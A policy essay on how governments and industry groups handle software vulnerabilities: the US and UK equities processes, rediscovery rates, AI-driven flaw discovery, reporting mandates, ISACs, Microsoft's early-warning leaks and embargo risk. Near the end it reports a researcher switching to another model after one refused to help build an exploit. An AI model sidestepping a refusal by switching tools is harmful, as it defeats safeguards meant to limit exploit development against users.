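On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw, how much harm would follow, and how likely someone else is to discover or learn of it. It considers whether the maker would produce a patch and whether users would install it. On the other side, it considers the intelligence or evidence the flaw could yield, the availability of other methods, and the risk that disclosure would expose how an agency works. It also considers relations with industry and allies. The default is to disclose unless there is an overriding interest in using the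 flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter gives these factors no weights, so in practice the board decides what counts as overriding.

The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can publish advice that protects users without describing the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or limit how agencies may use the flaws they keep.

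The most important exceptions come from agreements with outside parties. The charter accepts that a nondisclosure agreement with a company, or an understanding with a foreign partner, can restrict what the government may do with a flaw. An agency can also end up outside the process if it buys only the result of someone else's exploit, which is in effect output-only access. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said that it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

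### Britain's version

Britain published its process on November 29, 2018, when GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, acknowledged that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds. Its starting position is also disclosure, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. A technical panel is made up of experts from the intelligence agencies, and an Equity Board adds representatives of other departments. The chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs a committee that oversees the system and can hear disputed cases. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* identifies that official as the final arbiter, so the final decision rests with someone who is responsible for defense but works inside an intelligence agency. Within twelve months of a decision to keep a flaw secret,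 officials review it, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, welcomed the UK government's decision to publish its vulnerability equities process. But in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the group objected that the decision-makers seemed to come almost entirely from the intelligence community, and that GCHQ had not named the other departments on the board.

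Unlike the American charter, the British process has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which is led by a senior judge and checks how British authorities use surveillance powers. IPCO's *The Equities Process* records that the office began overseeing the equities process at the request of GCHQ's director, and that regulations gave this role a legal basis on December 8, 2022. Its inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but they questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. A board that reviews one case at a time might have a sensible reason to keep each of fifty flaws secret and not notice that together they leave the country badly exposed.

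Inspection also costs money. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among several duties the office has taken on without extra funding. The office's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million, and it warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. In Canada, two oversight bodies can similarly review the decisions of the country's signals-intelligence agency, CSE.

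### What is known of the results

American officials have long said that they disclose most of the vulnerabilities they find. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of those that had gone through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The other 9% included some that vendors had fixed before the agency told them. This figure gives every flaw equal weight, but the few that an agency keeps are presumably the most useful for breaking into systems.

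The first official count covers fiscal year 2023, when the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the yearly review does change some decisions.

The public count of disclosed flaws leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the process. Congress receives the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number they excluded from review, but in a classified report, so outsiders cannot work out a disclosure rate. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the law also requires a public figure for how many disclosed flaws were later patched. ODNI said that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. The office should have published appendices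 going back to 2018, but only the one for 2023 had appeared when Zero Day reported on it.

Estimates of the stockpile vary. Jason Healey of Columbia University concluded in 2016 that the government probably kept fewer than ten new zero-days a year and held dozens in all. The Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* mentions experts who put the stockpile at about 200. The official count of 29 new disclosures fits Healey's yearly figure reasonably well. If the NSA's 91% disclosure rate still held and applied to the whole government, it would have kept about three flaws, but both assumptions are shaky.

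At this scale, a board that meets monthly can discuss every disputed case, but it could not discuss each of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic alone has reported to open-source projects.

### EternalBlue

The best-known failure involved the theft of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, which Microsoft patched in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, hackers whom the US and British governments later identified as North Korean used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files for ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya,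 an attack that cost companies around the world billions of dollars.

The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to growing concern about stolen government hacking tools that attackers had used against victims in the United States and abroad.

Microsoft released a patch two months before WannaCry struck, so the victims were largely people who had not installed it. If the flaw had been disclosed five years earlier, many of them would have replaced or updated their machines by then, but some surely would not have. The stronger criticism of keeping a flaw secret is that the government usually also builds a reliable tool to exploit it, and a thief who takes the tool doesn't have to do that work.

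### The case for keeping some flaws, and for checking those who do

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, had earlier run the NSA's main hacking unit. He thought the government needed some vulnerabilities to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered ..." (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). IPCO says British agencies can use flaws to prevent terrorism and identify child abusers, for example. Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, called it naïve to think that a government should disclose every flaw. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that if his center were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for vulnerabilities and defenders would have less say in what happened to them.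 He also said that disclosure can sometimes make a product's users less safe. This could happen, for instance, when the maker no longer issues updates.

Most critics accept that agencies will continue to keep some flaws secret, but want someone outside the agencies to check those decisions. In 2016, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security, publishing yearly figures and subjecting the process to independent review. The PATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress the following year, would have written the process into law, put Homeland Security in charge of the board and had an inspector general report on it, but it did not pass. Congress later required the government to publish annual figures, which is how the number 39 became public.

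Independent review seems the most useful of these ideas and among the safest, because an inspector who is already cleared to read secret files adds little risk of a leak. The agencies also might not have raised IPCO's question about combined risk themselves. Counts are less informative, because an agency could disclose dozens of minor flaws and keep secret one in software that every hospital uses.

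### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Much of the disagreement is over how often a second party independently finds a flaw that the first already knows, which is called rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare, a secret flaw endangers the public mainly through theft, but if it is common, a government that keeps the flaw secret leaves its own citizens open to attacks it could have prevented.

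The lowest well-known estimate of how often other people find the same flaw comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a private group they call BUSBY. The median share of the underlying flaws that other people found and made public was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted about a year and a half or less.

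*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead counted duplicate reports in vendors' records. It examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that at least two parties had reported 12.7% of them, with rates from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. People often cite higher numbers from the paper's first version, which Naked Security summarized as 15% to 20% within the same year. The researchers corrected that version in October 2017 because Google's automated testing system had generated some of the Chrome duplicates and other repeat reports had come from the same person. The corrected figures are totals over periods that differ by product (2009 to 2017 for Chrome, 2016 to 2017 for Android), not yearly rates.

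The two studies looked at different groups. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often use similar tools on the same code and compete for the same bounties, so they ought to find the same flaws fairly often. A company that sells exploits to governments looks for flaws that those people miss. Neither study measures how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what an equities board most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND figures, which count only flaws that became public. The figures therefore miss every secret rediscovery, but they also include discoveries by researchers who meant no harm.

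A small difference in the yearly rate matters a great deal over time. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds a given flaw in any one year. If *r* stays constant, the chance that no one else finds the flaw in *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, so the chance that someone does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. The last column applies this formula to a stockpile of 50 flaws.

| Yearly rate *r* | Found within 1 year | Found within 3 years | Out of 50 flaws kept for 3 years |
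|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 8 |
| 20% (top of the uncorrected Harvard range) | 20% | 49% | 24 |
| 60% (assumed) | 60% | 94% | 47 |

No study has measured a rate of 60%, but the number isn't absurd. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, an executive at the exploit seller Exodus, put the average shelf life of a zero-day at about one year, far below RAND's 6.9 years. If zero-days expire at a constant rate, an average life of one year means about 63% expire each year. Brown's figure presumably includes flaws that vendors removed by accident while rewriting code, so the rate of rediscovery alone would be lower.

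The constant rate is also a simplification. Ablon and Bogart found that when others discovered a flaw, they tended to do so early, often within the first year. Others may therefore be less likely to find a flaw that has survived for five years than the formula implies, at least while search methods stay the same.

The rate also determines how often a board should review the flaws it keeps. At 5.7% a year, the risk reaches 5.7% between annual reviews. To keep the risk between reviews at that level, the board would have to reconsider each flaw about every three months if the rate were 20%, and about every 23 days if it were 60%. Trey Herr drew a similar conclusion from his own figures in 2017, telling CyberScoop that a high rate means the government should keep fewer flaws or scrutinize them more aggressively.

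### What AI does to the rate

AI should raise *r*, since many more people can now search the same code and many of them use the same few models. If a defender finds a flaw that a government has kept secret, the vendor issues a patch and the agency loses a tool. If an attacker finds it, people get hurt while the agency stays silent. Both outcomes weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. RAND has estimated that a US military program would need about $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how long vulnerabilities last, and shorter lives would presumably raise the cost.

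Some people who handle vulnerability reports already assume that AI findings cannot stay secret. In April 2026, one participant on an open-source security mailing list was tempted to give up on embargoes for flaws found by language models, reasoning that others could find them just as easily. Another agreed that such flaws should count as publicly known. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, added that the company was seeing separate groups using language models report the same flaw during the embargo.

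A later message in the discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), disputes this. Its writer had reported a dozen or so flaws to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. That is thin evidence, because if one report in ten were a duplicate, a batch of twelve would still contain none about 28% of the time. Lang's observation is also hard to weigh, because Lang gave no count of duplicates or of reports.

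Two studies from 2026 examined rediscovery under controlled conditions. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten other models could find real vulnerabilities that AI systems had already found. Over repeated attempts, the models could find most of them, but no single run came close to finding them all. Combining different models helped, since each missed different flaws. With extra context, there were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that none did. The easy ones were mostly in JavaScript and PHP, which many websites use, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C. Operating systems contain a lot of C and are among the targets intelligence agencies care about most.

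*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) is a harder test on a much smaller sample of six flaws that public evidence links to Mythos. GPT-5.5 rediscovered two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. The public models of spring 2026 therefore could not reliably reproduce Mythos's findings, at least with the search effort the researchers allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

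Neither study measures *r*. In both, the researchers gave the model the file containing the flaw, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. But they could not reproduce the effect of thousands of people running searches for a year. AI had also found all of the flaws originally, whereas specialists working by hand probably found many of those in a government's stockpile. No published data from 2026 appear to show how quickly others now find flaws of that kind.

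The agencies could test how easily others would find the flaws they already hold by running the best downloadable models on their own machines against the affected software and recording how many the models find. Any flaw that such a model finds in an afternoon is unlikely to stay secret. The yearly review would be a natural time for this test, although a year now looks too long to wait when flaws are easier to find.

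### Duties to report in China and the European Union

The American and British processes govern only what agencies already know. Other governments require companies to tell them about vulnerabilities.

Under China's rule, which took effect on September 1, 2021, a vendor must report a vulnerability in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, as Mosk explains. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, and nobody may share them with an organization abroad other than the vendor. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure normally requires.

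The European reporting duty is narrower. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on to its counterparts in other member states where the product is sold, but can delay this for security reasons.

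| | What officials learn | When | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | What their own agencies find or acquire | No general deadline for vendors | Keep it, after a review |
| China | Vulnerabilities in vendors' products, whether or not anyone exploits them | Within two days | No published equities process |
| European Union | Vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting | First warning within 24 hours | Warn other member states and help to limit the damage |

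China's rule gives the state by far the most advance knowledge of flaws, because a ministry that hears of them within two days will often know about them weeks before a patch exists. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced in 2023 how reports to the ministry could reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that an increase in zero-day attacks by Chinese state hackers probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but Microsoft did not show that any particular attack used a flaw that a vendor had reported. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) argues in *Crash exploit and burn* that since 2016 China has been turning East Asia's zero-day market into a supply line for its military and intelligence services, so some of the increase could have come from there.

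The rule has not hidden flaws in Chinese products from everyone else. Mosk counted 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products that became public between October 2025 and September 2026, and 94% of them had a CVE and appeared in the US national database. An independent issuer had published 44% of the Chinese firms' CVEs on behalf of researchers. The concern is about the time before a flaw is published, which these records do not cover.

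In Europe, dozens of security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that the planned reporting duty would create a stock of unpatched vulnerabilities that many agencies could see. They feared leaks and wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or surveillance. The duty covers only exploited flaws, which reduces the danger because at least one attacker already knows each of them, but other attackers could still learn about a flaw from a report. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too soon to judge whether governments can keep the reports safe.

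### Flaws found by private AI

American law gives the government no general right to know what vulnerabilities an AI company's models find, but companies have told it about some. On a plain reading, the VEP covers these, since its charter applies to vulnerabilities the government learns of, even if no agency discovered them. On the same reading, it would cover any that officials find while previewing a new model before its release.

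In practice, the process could cover few of the flaws that companies find. The charter allows a company to share a finding under an agreement that limits what the government can do with it. A company may also describe a flaw too vaguely for anyone to review, as happened with the FBI and the iPhone. The board's decision binds only the government, so a company can still warn the software's maker itself. An agency can ask the company to keep quiet, and the charter has no procedure for such requests. Britain's NCSC has made a clearer promise about flaws that outsiders report to it. It keeps them out of the equities process and undertakes to disclose them all, according to Townsend in SecurityWeek. A company that reports a flaw to the NCSC can therefore expect British intelligence not to withhold it.

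A dispute over cryptography tested these arrangements in early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. According to a summary by the news site Digg, The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

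The companies answered on December 5 with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that disclosure should be careful but research should not slow down, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

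Goldwasser applies the rediscovery argument to mathematics. If other laboratories are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, a pause by two American companies mainly delays the people who would design replacements. The NSA has not published its reasons, but there is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A vendor can often patch a program in weeks, but replacing a cryptographic method in browsers, bank cards and industrial equipment takes years, and anyone who learned of a practical attack could use it in the meantime. This is a better reason to withhold the details of an attack than to stop the research.

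The equities process fits this situation badly. Under the charter, when another agency finds a flaw in a cryptographic function that the NSA has approved, it reports the flaw to the NSA, which then submits it for review. But a request to stop looking for flaws never reaches the board, so Commerce and Treasury would have no formal say in it, even though companies and banks depend on the result. The two laboratories and the government know which methods are weaker than people thought, while banks and hospitals have only the companies' assurance that they can wait.

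## Sector information-sharing centers and early-warning groups

Many banks, hospitals and utilities belong to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which organizations in one industry tell each other about attacks and weaknesses. These centers warn thousands of members, usually after a flaw is public or an attack has begun. Much smaller groups of software makers and security companies learn of particular flaws before a patch is available. These smaller groups are the closest precedent for giving a few organizations early access to what an AI model finds.

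### How a center works

Sector information-sharing centers grew out of a directive that President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. Private companies owned most of the banks, power lines and telephone networks that the government wanted to protect, so the directive encouraged them to set up a single center for exchanging information with each other and with federal agencies. Instead, each industry built its own, starting with financial firms in 1999. By December 2021, the National Council of ISACs, which coordinates the centers, had 27 members.

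A typical warning starts when one member, such as a bank, notices an attack and sends the center the network addresses and files involved. Analysts there compare the report with others, remove anything that would identify the bank, and send the rest to members with advice. The bank gets nothing back for that report, but it benefits when another member is attacked first and reports it. Most centers rely on membership fees. Many offer tiers, from a basic feed of warnings to full participation, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

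Warnings usually carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of rules on who else may see them.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who received it directly |
| AMBER+STRICT | Those in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
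| CLEAR (formerly WHITE) | Anyone |

Suppose the financial center sends an AMBER warning about a flaw in payment software. A member bank can tell its technicians and any clients who need to protect themselves. It cannot tell a credit union that does not belong to the center unless whoever issued the warning agrees. The labels have no legal force of their own, so a center depends on membership agreements, good faith and the threat of expulsion to get members to follow them.

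### A center for banks and a center for counties

The financial center, FS-ISAC, has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. Members receive written advisories, take part in exercises and can join a call within hours of a major incident. One firm used two of the center's reports on fraudulent North Korean IT workers to identify someone who had applied for 12 jobs there. Members pay for these services, which a large bank can easily afford.

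The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves American states, counties, school districts, libraries and police departments. Many of them have few security staff or none, so besides passing on warnings, it runs a round-the-clock monitoring center and helps members after break-ins. Federal money supported it from 2005 and kept membership free. In 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ended a $10 million agreement with the center's parent, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, as Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) recounts, and MS-ISAC began charging fees.

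When federal funding ended, the center had 18,574 members, including every state and territory. Eight months later it had 5,618, Cybersecurity Dive reported. More than half of the remaining members were covered by memberships their states had bought for localities. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access. Kentucky could apparently have stayed but decided membership was not worth the price. Of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, 254 had free or discounted memberships. The parent nonprofit spent about $1 million a month subsidizing the center in 2025 and would not commit to how long it would continue the remaining subsidies.

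Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to restore the federal money. Without that money, a center with poor members must either charge members who can't pay or find a sponsor. The Center for Internet Security (2026) found a sponsor for a single project, a pilot with OpenAI that it announced in September 2026. Participating governments will use OpenAI's models to find and rank weaknesses and to help repair them. Small members need this direct help with triage more than another feed of alerts, but the announcement did not include the number of participants.

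### The legal footing

Companies hesitate to share warnings because doing so could expose them to lawsuits, and competitors who regularly exchange information also have to worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not require companies to share, but it shields them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share cyber threat indicators with the federal government or each other. The act's definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so it covers a bank that warns another about a flaw as well as one that reports an attack. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that material given to the government is also exempt from public-records requests, and that sharing it does not waive legal privileges.

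Congress gave the law a ten-year life and has not managed to renew it for long since.

- The law first lapsed on September 30, 2025. On November 12 Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025).
- It lapsed again on January 30. President Trump signed a renewal four days later that ran to September 30 and, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, reached back to cover the time since the first expiry.
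- A stopgap measure then moved the deadline to December 11, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension through 2035.

In early December, the law was therefore in force but due to expire in less than a week. A long renewal has bipartisan support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants it to include a ban on government pressure over online speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that exchange threat intelligence and had not seen "too much change" in sharing so far. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. That seems plausible, since newcomers have more reason to wait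 than companies with years of practice and a lawyer's approval have to stop. He also wanted Congress to update the law's definitions for AI.

The Department of Homeland Security has revived a separate federal council for discussions between government and industry, now called ANCHOR-CI. Its charter omits the liability shield that its predecessor offered, and the security chief of the health-sector center objected in Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

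### Who contributes, and what the centers did about Mythos

Good figures on contributions are scarce. FS-ISAC's annual review gives the number of members, countries and event attendees (about 5,000 in person and 68,000 online) but not the number of firms that submitted a report. Firms have more incentive to read warnings than to report break-ins, because only reporting carries a risk.

The state and local center offers a rough test. Much of its data comes automatically from security software on about 400,000 devices and from nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors. The center lost about 70% of its members, but the number of devices and sensors fell only slightly. Most of the members who left may have contributed little and mainly received information. But thousands of localities had neither paid nor canceled, and the center had only just begun to disconnect them, so some of their sensors may still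 have been running.

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the centers mostly sent out general advice, which did not tell a small bank, for example, which of its programs had a new flaw. FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* told firms to patch internet-facing systems first, cut repair deadlines from weeks to days and assume that attackers would exploit every vulnerability. It also urged them to join vendors' early-access programs for fixes, and to develop and test repairs with other firms before disclosure. The Center for Internet Security, the parent of the state and local center, was calmer in its *Mythos AI*, which told leaders to expect more flaws of familiar kinds. The water sector's center, WaterISAC, issued its own notice, *Claude Mythos Preview*. WaterISAC labeled its notice CLEAR and FS-ISAC marked its advice WHITE, so non-members could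 read both.

Only large firms had that information, and at first their contracts kept them from sharing it. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners of Project Glasswing. An Anthropic spokesperson said in teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers would target them. The 2015 law did not help because it does not alter private contracts. On May 18, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers and the public, subject to responsible disclosure. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that the change let JPMorganChase formally share such vulnerabilities with community and regional banks for the first time.

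A person quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* said that smaller banks lacked the money and computing power to use Mythos, and that big banks were sharing data on what they found. There seems to be no public count of Mythos findings that went through FS-ISAC or any other center. An opinion article in American Banker, *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers*, calls FS-ISAC the right body to deliver zero-days to small banks quickly, provided it gets a mandate and more resources. But a small bank usually can't repair the software it runs. If thousands of firms received details of an unpatched flaw, most could do little except disconnect the product, and any of them could leak the details. Sending only a description of the affected product and a temporary defense would carry less risk.

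The centers also lack staff who confirm flaws and coordinate repairs. Several clearinghouses founded in 2026, including Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle, aim to do that work. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI, which the Department of Homeland Security was to set up with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House cyber office. In February 2026 a senior official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The AI ISAC does not appear to have launched since then.

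### Microsoft's early warnings and their leaks

Antivirus and firewall makers can't patch Windows, but they can block attacks on customers who haven't yet installed a patch. To do that, they need to know what an attack will look like. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security companies details of a flaw shortly before the patch comes out. Until 2025, the details often included a proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates the flaw. Members can then have their defenses ready on the day attackers start to study the patch.

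The program has had one confirmed leak and two suspected ones. In March 2012, exploit code for a flaw in the Windows remote-desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch, and it matched material Microsoft had given members. Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its nondisclosure agreement. In 2021, attacks on Exchange email servers surged just before Microsoft released its patch, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had passed on code it had sent out a week or so earlier. It does not appear to have published a conclusion.

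The 2025 case concerned a flaw in SharePoint, a Microsoft product for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft notified members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro. The first known attempts to exploit the flaw also date from July 7, a day before the first patch. Attackers later compromised dozens of government agencies and companies. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) names two Chinese state groups among the attackers, and a third China-based group that used the flaw to spread ransomware.

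Childs thought the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in the program had used the information to build the exploits, as Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports. The timing supports him but doesn't prove him right. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, so people outside the program also knew there was a flaw to look for.

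Microsoft responded by limiting the advance notice it gives members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China (the company confirmed this in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025)). These members now receive a general written description instead of the exploit code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). China's two-day reporting rule covers vendors' own products, so it may not apply to a Microsoft flaw. Under the new policy, Microsoft does not have to settle that question or prove who leaked. However, customers of honest Chinese security companies will probably get protection later than before.

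### The linux-distros list

Linux comes in many versions, called distributions, whose makers each package the shared code and send out updates. If one maker released a fix early, attackers could use it against the users of all the other distributions. The makers can prepare fixes together on a private mailing list called linux-distros. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the list's rules, which are far stricter than an ISAC's.

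To join the list, a distribution must have users outside its own organization and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. According to the policy, users of a slow distribution would gain little from a few days' notice. A distribution that merely rebuilds another normally can't join. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in the public security list, must vouch for the applicant, and members of the public can discuss the application. Members must also contribute work to the list, so in principle nobody can only receive information.

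An embargo on the list can last at most 14 days, and the organizers prefer less than seven. The list encrypts each message separately for every subscriber. Its rules roughly match AMBER, except that members may not tell customers or colleagues outside the team handling the fix, and may not quietly ship the fix early. A member who leaks must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate, and explain what will prevent another leak. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for outsiders to fix it too, but may hold back exploit code for up to 30 days.

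These rules select recipients for their ability to fix flaws quickly, regardless of how important their users are, so a hospital could never qualify. Excluding hospitals is sensible for unpatched flaws, because a hospital is safer if the distribution it uses has a fix ready.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Every extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. Let *p* be the chance that any one member leaks a given flaw before the embargo ends, and *n* the number of members. If members leak independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is the rediscovery formula with members in place of years. The second column below sets *p* at 1%. The third treats that 1% as the risk over a 90-day embargo, assumes the risk is the same every day, and shortens the embargo to 14 days. The last column keeps the original length but gives full details to only 12 members. Everyone else gets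 a vague warning, with an assumed 0.1% chance of a leak that would help an attacker.

| Members | 1% risk each | Embargo cut from 90 days to 14 | Full details to 12 members only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 2% | 11% |
| 50 | 39% | 8% | 15% |
| 200 | 87% | 27% | 27% |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and Microsoft's record suggests that it is too high for a well-run program. From 2008 to mid-2025, the company released about 200 monthly rounds of patches, with three known or suspected leaks. If each member had a 1% risk of leaking in each round, even a group of 12 would have leaked in about 23 rounds. Either the typical member's risk is much lower than 1% or most leaks go unnoticed.

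The independence assumption also hides differences between members. In a group of 50 with an average risk of 1%, one member might have a 30% chance of leaking and the other 49 about 0.4% each. The chance of a leak would then be 43%, close to the 39% in the table. Removing the risky member would lower it to 18%, whereas removing one member from a uniform group would barely change it. Microsoft's restriction follows this logic, provided the company has identified the right members.

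A single break-in may also expose several members at once. If all 50 members kept their messages with one email provider and the only danger was a break-in there, the chance of a leak would be 1% rather than 39%, but the intruder would get every flaw the group was discussing. The formula also covers only one flaw. At these rates, a group of 12 that handled 100 flaws a year should expect about 11 to leak, which matters when AI models produce thousands of reports.

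Shorter embargoes probably help less than the table suggests, because leaks don't occur evenly over time. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes several leaks that happened when someone released a fix. In 2023, for instance, the firmware maker Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on the LogoFAIL flaws eight days early. Jericho also estimates that a couple of dozen people at a single company may see one report, once managers, lawyers and executives are involved. Groups can therefore reduce *p* by limiting who sees a report inside each member organization, as linux-distros tries to do.

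### Working out a flaw from public clues

The formula leaves out people who were never told about a flaw but can work it out without a leak from those who were. In spring 2026, Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious Linux flaw, later called Dirty Frag, under an embargo due to end on May 12. The fix was already public but not labeled as a security fix. A researcher known for spotting such changes posted a link to it without comment. Another researcher, who had no inside information, studied the change and published a working exploit on May 7.

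That took skilled people, and AI agents can now do some of the same work. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described a flaw that let outsiders request files they should not see. CIRCL (2026) lists what is probably the same flaw, which was reported on August 11 and had a patch posted publicly for discussion on August 14. According to Willison (2026), Madhavapeddy's website received attempts to exploit the flaw within about ten minutes of such a patch appearing. He then found that his own agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. When Claude Fable refused the task, he used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough for attackers.

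The ten-minute figure is weaker evidence than it looks because automated scanners try this kind of request on websites all the time, so some of the probes could have been a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is more convincing, although it concerns one fairly simple flaw. The experiment also means a vague warning may not be much safer than a detailed one. If a one-line description let an agent find the flaw, the 0.1% in the table's last column would be far too low, and holding back the details would achieve little.

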